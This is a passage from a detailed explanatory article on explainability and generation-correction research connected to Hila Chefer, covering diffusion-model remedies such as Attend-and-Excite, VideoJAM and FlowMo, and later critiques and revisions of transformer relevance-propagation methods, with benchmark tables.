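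Attend-and-Excite is limited to what the generator can already produce. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero, tend to look less realistic, for example like paintings. The loss only encourages each subject to appear somewhere in the image, so it does not enforce relations such as "riding on" or "beneath".

### Whether it carries over to newer generators

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, both from 2024, put words and image patches into one sequence instead of using separate cross-attention, so the word tokens also change from layer to layer. Researchers can still read the part of the attention map that links patches to words. Like Attend-and-Excite, *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* (2024) uses such maps to update the latent at early steps. It also adds losses that make the maps agree across layers and text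 encoders and keep different subjects from overlapping.

Bill, Simsar and Hofmann (2025), in *FOCUS*, tested the Attend-and-Excite loss on two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, with 150 prompts that name two to four subjects. They applied one correction per step, scaled by a common formula, instead of the original thresholds and repeated updates. When 50 people compared pairs of images, those made with the loss won 53% of their comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5, against 45% for the unmodified model. On FLUX.1 they won 49%, against 46%. All six automatic scores rose slightly on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but five of the six fell slightly on FLUX.1. Generation took about twice as long with the loss.

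Bill and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with the same loss, which avoids the extra time during generation. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 won 56% of its comparisons, against 39% for the original. Fine-tuning FLUX.1 brought no gain in the human study (50% against 51%). The loss can still help newer models, but the benefit is much smaller than in 2023 and depends on the model.

The newer generators still show neglect, despite the smaller benefit. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that FLUX.1's accuracy fell from 81% on prompts with two objects to 18% on prompts with six. Stable Diffusion 3.5's fell from 82% to 24%.

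Their remedy acts on the words instead of the image. They trained simple classifiers on the key vectors of the word tokens in FLUX.1, and the best classifier predicted with 91% accuracy whether the object would be missing from the final picture. They then shifted the key vectors further in the direction that indicates a missing object, which causes the model to add it. This raised FLUX.1's accuracy to 92% with two objects and 40% with six.

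In 100 images where FLUX.1 had left out an object, applying the shift to the missing object's word restored the object in 70% of cases, compared with 14% when applying it to the words for objects already present. Baek and colleagues did not compare their method with Attend-and-Excite, but both methods find an internal sign of neglect and act on it during generation.

### From analysing a failure to fixing it

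In *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) examined how Stable Diffusion represents a concept. Their method, Conceptor, takes 100 generated images of a concept and learns a weighted mix of up to 50 vocabulary words that can reproduce them. The mix for "president" included particular people, and removing "Trump" from it made the president in one image look like Obama. In images of a "crane", the machine's shape came from the bird, and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the machine's structure. Conceptor also exposed biases that are hard to see in the images. It is mainly a diagnostic tool, though changing a word's weight also gives some control over the image.

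In *VideoJAM*, Chefer, Singer and colleagues (2025) investigated why video generators produce joggers who step on the same leg twice and hoops that pass through people, and they based a remedy on what they found. When they shuffled the frames of 35,000 training videos, the model's training loss hardly rose over the first 60 of 100 generation steps, which settle the coarse motion. Training had therefore done little to make the model learn how things move.

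VideoJAM adds a second training task, predicting how each pixel moves between frames, and uses the model's own motion predictions to guide generation. After this training, shuffling the frames sharply raised the model's loss. Human raters preferred the motion in VideoJAM's videos to the original model's in 82.0% of comparisons for a 4-billion-parameter model and 72.7% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The method still works less well when the moving object is small in the frame or when objects interact in complex ways, such as a foot kicking a ball.

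*FlowMo* (Shaulov, Hazan and colleagues, 2025), which Chefer co-authored, makes a similar correction without any training. People rated several hundred generated videos, and the model's internal predictions fluctuated more over time in the incoherent ones. FlowMo finds the patch with the largest fluctuation and shifts the latent to reduce it, much as Attend-and-Excite acts on the most neglected word. In comparisons on the generator Wan2.1, raters preferred the motion with FlowMo 44.3% of the time and without it 16.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. An automatic measure of the amount of motion fell only from 83.21% to 81.96%, which suggests that FlowMo did not simply make the videos more static. Generation took 2.39 times as long with FlowMo.

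Chefer's 2026 work at Black Forest Labs also starts from a flaw in training, though it does not use relevance maps. Image generators are usually trained with the same amount of noise on every part of an image, and Chefer and colleagues argue that a model can then often remove the noise using nearby patches alone, without learning what the image shows. Their method, Self-Flow, puts more noise on some tokens than on others, so the model has to use the cleaner ones to work out the rest. It also trains the model to predict the internal features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from a cleaner version of the image.

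### What Chefer says explanations are for

On her homepage, Chefer says that studying models' inner mechanisms lets her build tools for "effective model interpretation, correction, and control". Her recorded talks include one called "Transformer Explainability Beyond Accountability" and another on using attention to improve accuracy and robustness. In a lecture she gave at the Technion in April 2025 and later for ELLIS Unit Jena, she set out to analyse why image and video generators fail and to use the findings to build remedies.

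She has said less about the risks of AI, and mostly in co-authored papers. The VideoJAM paper acknowledges that people could misuse video generation, says that its method adds no specific new risk, and supports tools that detect bias and limit malicious use. The Conceptor paper suggests that exposing a generator's hidden biases can give ethical debates a factual basis.

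## Later tests and revisions of the relevance methods, 2022 to 2026

While Chefer was using relevance maps to correct classifiers, other researchers examined the theory behind the maps and the tests that supported them. Most of the theoretical criticism concerned LRP, so it applies more to Transformer Attribution than to Generic Attention Explainability, which has no LRP step. In 2025, Chefer co-authored a revision of LRP and a new test for relevance maps.

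### Doubts about the theory behind LRP

Transformer Attribution bases its relevance scores on Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework that Grégoire Montavon and colleagues published in 2017 and that many researchers cite as the mathematical justification for LRP. It starts from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function using its gradient at a nearby reference point, called the root point. For an input $x$ and a root point $\tilde{x}$,

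$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

Each term of the sum is the relevance of one input. If the score at the root point is zero, the terms add up to the whole score. Deep Taylor Decomposition applies this idea to one layer at a time, and different root points lead to different LRP rules.

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) analysed the framework for ReLU networks. Such a network divides the possible inputs into many small regions, and within each region the output changes linearly with the input. The formula is reliable only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. They then tested four common rules on a small random network, and every rule chose some root points outside the input's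 region.

Deep Taylor Decomposition also leaves the choice of root point to the user. If the root point stays fixed when the input changes slightly, the result is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, although the method was supposed to be more stable than that. If the root point moves with the input, a suitable choice can justify any relevance map.

In 2020, Leon Sixt and colleagues had already found that applying LRP rules which pass on only positive contributions amounts to multiplying many matrices with no negative entries. After enough layers, the product keeps a single pattern, whichever class is being explained. This may be why plain LRP hardly responded to the class in Chefer's 2021 tests. In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues disputed Sixt's finding, but when Sixt and Landgraf repeated the Arras group's experiment, the maps for a correct answer, a wrong answer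 and a different question looked the same.

Transformer Attribution also passes on only non-negative contributions in most layers, so its LRP stage has the same weak justification. The proofs do not carry over exactly because transformers use smooth functions such as GELU and softmax, but these functions complicate the theory without making it more reliable. The problem matters less in practice, because multiplying by gradients makes the final map depend on the class. The objection removes one reason to trust the maps but does not show that they are wrong, since a poorly derived rule can still rank pixels well.

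### Repairing conservation

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), including Montavon and Lior Wolf, looked for the places where a transformer breaks conservation. They started from Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input value by its gradient and is equivalent to a simple form of LRP.

The worst failure was in LayerNorm, a step that shifts and rescales a set of values to a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1. If $x$ is its input and $y$ its output, Gradient × Input gives

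$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through. The reason is that doubling all the input values leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradients imply that the values together contributed nothing.

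Attention breaks conservation less severely. A token affects the result through both its content and the attention weights it helps set. Gradient × Input counts both effects, so the total can grow or shrink.

Ali and colleagues fixed both steps by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when computing the explanation. A programmer only has to add a few commands that stop gradients from passing through these values, then run Gradient × Input as usual. On film-review sentences, this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.016 for Generic Attention Explainability. The simpler code largely removes Chefer's objection that LRP is complicated to implement.

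For the main test, the team started with an empty input and added tokens in order of relevance. A good map makes the probability of the correct class rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. These are the results on four of the nine datasets:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film-review sentences (SST-2) | Molecules (BACE) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
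| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Repaired LRP | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

The repaired LRP beat Generic Attention Explainability on all nine datasets, both in this test and in one that removed the least relevant tokens first. Most of the improvement over Gradient × Input came from the LayerNorm repair, which alone reached 0.907 on SST-2. The gap is unusually large on handwritten digits, where raw attention from the last layer scored 0.862. Rollout and Generic Attention Explainability therefore probably did poorly on the digits because of how they combine layers.

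Ali and colleagues also confirmed that Generic Attention Explainability does not conserve relevance. It was not designed to, so its weaker test results are the more serious criticism. Both 2021 methods use ordinary gradients that have passed through LayerNorm, so they may have some of the same distortion. However, the team's proofs are for Gradient × Input, not gradients multiplied by attention weights, and the team did not test Transformer Attribution.

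The repair was incomplete. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the early implementation used LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the feed-forward network that follows each one. Treating attention weights as constants also means a token gets no credit for directing attention towards other tokens.

Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, which passes relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. According to *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), AttnLRP uses a Taylor approximation for softmax, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, and passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged. Transformer Attribution's normalization also gives each factor half. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) keeps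 more of Chefer's design. It restricts LRP to the attention heads it identifies as important, then combines the layers as Transformer Attribution does.

### Whether a highlighted token helps or hurts

A relevance map can pick out an influential token but get the direction of its influence wrong. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a test for this error that removes the token with the largest score, positive or negative, from the input. If the score was positive, the model's confidence in its answer should fall, and the explanation counts as a violation if confidence rises instead.

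Their transformer tests used VisualBERT and LXMERT, the two question-answering models from Chefer's 2021 experiments. The table also shows the average drop in confidence when they removed 5% to 50% of the tokens in order of relevance.

| Method | Violation rate (lower is better) | Fall in confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.468 | 0.028 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 | 0.148 |
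| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.073 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.265 | 0.194 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 0.212 | 0.318 |

Raw attention was barely better than chance at getting the direction right. The two 2021 methods did much better, and Generic Attention Explainability had the best average on all five measures in the study. This supports Chefer's decision to drop LRP, at least for these models.

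Even so, the top-ranked token lowered the model's confidence in its answer about a fifth of the time. This may be because both methods discard negative values in each head before averaging. Removing a token can also disrupt a model's output for reasons unrelated to the token's relevance. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this effect by averaging results from three ways of removing tokens.

Their other experiments suggest that both the sign and the size of the gradient help. On one visual question-answering dataset, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying it by the gradient cut the rate to 0.06, while using only the gradient's sign gave 0.27 and using only its size gave 0.25.

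### Giving relevance to position

Attention on its own does not account for the order of tokens, so transformers add positional information. A ViT adds a learned position vector to each patch's vector at the input. Yarden Bakish, Itamar Zimerman, Chefer and Wolf argued in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to positional information and therefore break conservation.

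They treat every input as a pair consisting of a token and its position. For learned position vectors, the relevance of position $P_i$ is

$$R(P_i) = P_i \, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

where $E_i$ is the token's content and $z_i$ is the sum of the two. Suppose one value in $z_i$ is 4, with 3 coming from the patch and 1 from its position. If that value has a relevance of 1, the patch gets 0.75 and the position gets 0.25. A method that counts only the patch loses the 0.25.

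Language models such as LLaMA instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. The new method assigns each rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. It stores these scores separately for every layer, then adds up the positive ones. The propagation rules conserve relevance, but because the method discards negative scores at the end, the final map no longer adds up to the prediction.

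Bakish and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of DeiT, a version of ViT that needs less training data. The perturbation columns use maps for the predicted class.

| Model and method | Negative test (higher is better) | Positive test (lower is better) | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AttnLRP | 52.19 | 10.78 | 50.10 |
| Base, with position | 54.97 | 9.92 | 51.40 |
| Small, AttnLRP | 50.66 | 10.51 | 50.00 |
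| Small, with position | 53.48 | 9.14 | 51.70 |
| Tiny, AttnLRP | 43.83 | 2.80 | 52.85 |
| Tiny, with position | 50.13 | 3.58 | 55.92 |

The new method improved the negative test results and the segmentation score for every model. On the positive test, it did better in three of six comparisons, counting those that used maps for the true class. On DeiT-Base, it did worse for the true class (9.24 against 8.03).

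The gains on text are smaller than Bakish and colleagues' description suggests. They report a 51% cut in error on Tiny-LLaMA, a small language model, but that figure comes from a variant that uses only position relevance. The variant lowered the error from 8.065 to 3.918, while the full method lowered it to 4.915, a 39% cut. The full method was also slightly worse than AttnLRP on one of the four Tiny-LLaMA scores (4.082 against 4.030, where lower is better), although they state that it was better on all four.

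Maps made only from position relevance did about as well as AttnLRP in many of the tests and tended to cover more of the object. Bakish and colleagues take this as a sign that position carries information that older methods missed. But in the language models, the method automatically assigns half the relevance of the queries and keys to the rotation that encodes position. The queries and keys also depend on the words, so a good score for a position-only map does not show that position alone mattered.

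The omission probably has little effect on Transformer Attribution when it explains a ViT, because that method measures relevance at the attention maps and never divides it at the input between a patch and its position. The paper compares the new method only with AttnLRP, so its results don't show whether the new method outperforms either method from 2021.

### Repainting pixels instead of deleting them

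Perturbation tests assume that a model changes its prediction because it has lost relevant information, but it may instead be reacting to an image unlike anything in its training data. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show photographs in which deleting or blurring random pixels changes the prediction, sometimes to "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain", even though the object is still easy to see.

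Their test replaces the relevant pixels with something plausible. If a classifier's first choice is "dog" and its second choice is "cat", the test works as follows:

1. It averages the relevance map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels and selects the top 10%.
2. A version of Stable Diffusion made for filling in missing areas repaints those patches with the prompt "cat".
3. If the classifier's first choice does not become "cat", the map scores zero.
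4. If it does, the test produces a new relevance map for "cat" and checks where its highest scores lie.
5. It repeats the process for larger shares of the image, up to 50%.

The score in step 4 is

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|},$$

where $T'$ is the most relevant area for "cat" after repainting, $T$ is the most relevant area for "cat" before it, and $M$ is the repainted area. A high score means that the new evidence for "cat" lies where the repainting took place or where the original image already looked like a cat. The check depends on the same explanation method that the test is evaluating. A method that highlighted the same area in every image would get full marks on this step, though the prediction would still have to change.

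Cohen and colleagues assessed how well each test distinguishes useful maps from random ones. They measured the distance between the average score of real explanation methods and the score of random maps, on a scale adjusted to make the tests comparable. A larger distance indicates a better test.

| Treatment of pixels | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
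| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting separated the real maps best on the three convolutional networks. On ViT, blurring did slightly better than repainting and the average colour did almost as well, so the case for using repainting on transformers is weaker. Cohen and colleagues suggest that ViT handles unnatural images better.

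The best explanation method also depended on the test. On the convolutional networks, the top scores on the older tests went to SmoothGrad, whose maps consist of scattered points, while those on the repainting test went to Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that removing scattered pixels makes an image look especially unnatural, which gives SmoothGrad an unfair advantage.

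In a user study, 22 people gave 656 responses to pairs of maps on which the new test and an older one disagreed. They overwhelmingly preferred the map that the new test ranked higher. Cohen and colleagues present this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but people can judge only a map's plausibility, because they cannot see what the classifier relied on.

The test evaluates maps only for the model's first choice, and repainting is slow. The second choice must also be something Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which left 704 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for ViT. When more than 50% of the image is repainted, the generator often just adds another object.

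How much this weakens the 2021 scores on ViT depends on what replaced the masked pixels. Blank pixels would amount to deletion, the least reliable treatment for ViT in the table, while the average colour would be much less of a problem. In either case, the result should still hold in part, because Transformer Attribution's scores in the positive and negative tests were about 37 points apart. Both tests mask the same share of each image, so unnatural pixels alone are unlikely to produce such a large gap.

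Small differences between methods are less reliable. Transformer Attribution's one-point lead over rollout in the negative test and its near tie with Generic Attention Explainability could reflect the shape of the masked areas as much as the quality of the maps. The 2021 question-answering tests removed words and image regions instead of pixels, so these findings do not apply to them directly.

Cohen and colleagues also tried Liu's violation test on image classifiers and found that it could not distinguish real maps from random ones. It did distinguish them in Liu's experiments on question answering, where random scores had more than twice the violation rate of Generic Attention Explainability. The test may work better when it removes a meaningful unit, such as a word or an object, than when it removes pixels.

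### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews still treat the 2021 methods as standard tools. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, use them as their two examples of transformer explanations based on relevance propagation, and note that skip connections and links between images and text remain difficult for such methods. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, started a citation search on models that combine several kinds of data from a paper by Chefer and colleagues. They found that researchers mostly evaluated explanations without a consistent procedure. Neither review ran new tests of the 2021 methods.

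Newer benchmarks do not always include Chefer's two 2021 relevance methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods, including rollout and AttnLRP but neither of Chefer's, on eight image models. Rollout's maps were stable when the image changed slightly, but they located objects poorly. Of the seven transformer variants, rollout and AttnLRP could run only on the original ViT.

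Many newer image transformers restrict attention to small windows or merge tokens between layers. The 2021 methods would need changes to work on these models because they multiply attention maps from successive layers, which requires the same tokens in every layer. Their scores on ViT do not reflect this limitation.

*HiLRP* introduces new LRP rules for these designs. When Nishankar and colleagues extended AttnLRP to five of them without suitable rules, the total relevance either fell to zero or grew severalfold. The maps still located objects well, because a map whose values sum to zero can have its highest value in the right place. Good localisation therefore does not show that a map divides up the prediction correctly.

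The same team found that a map with the same central blob for every image did extremely well when tested on whether its highest point fell on the object. It also beat most real methods on average precision, because the test objects were large and central. A similar effect may have raised the 2021 segmentation scores on ImageNet.
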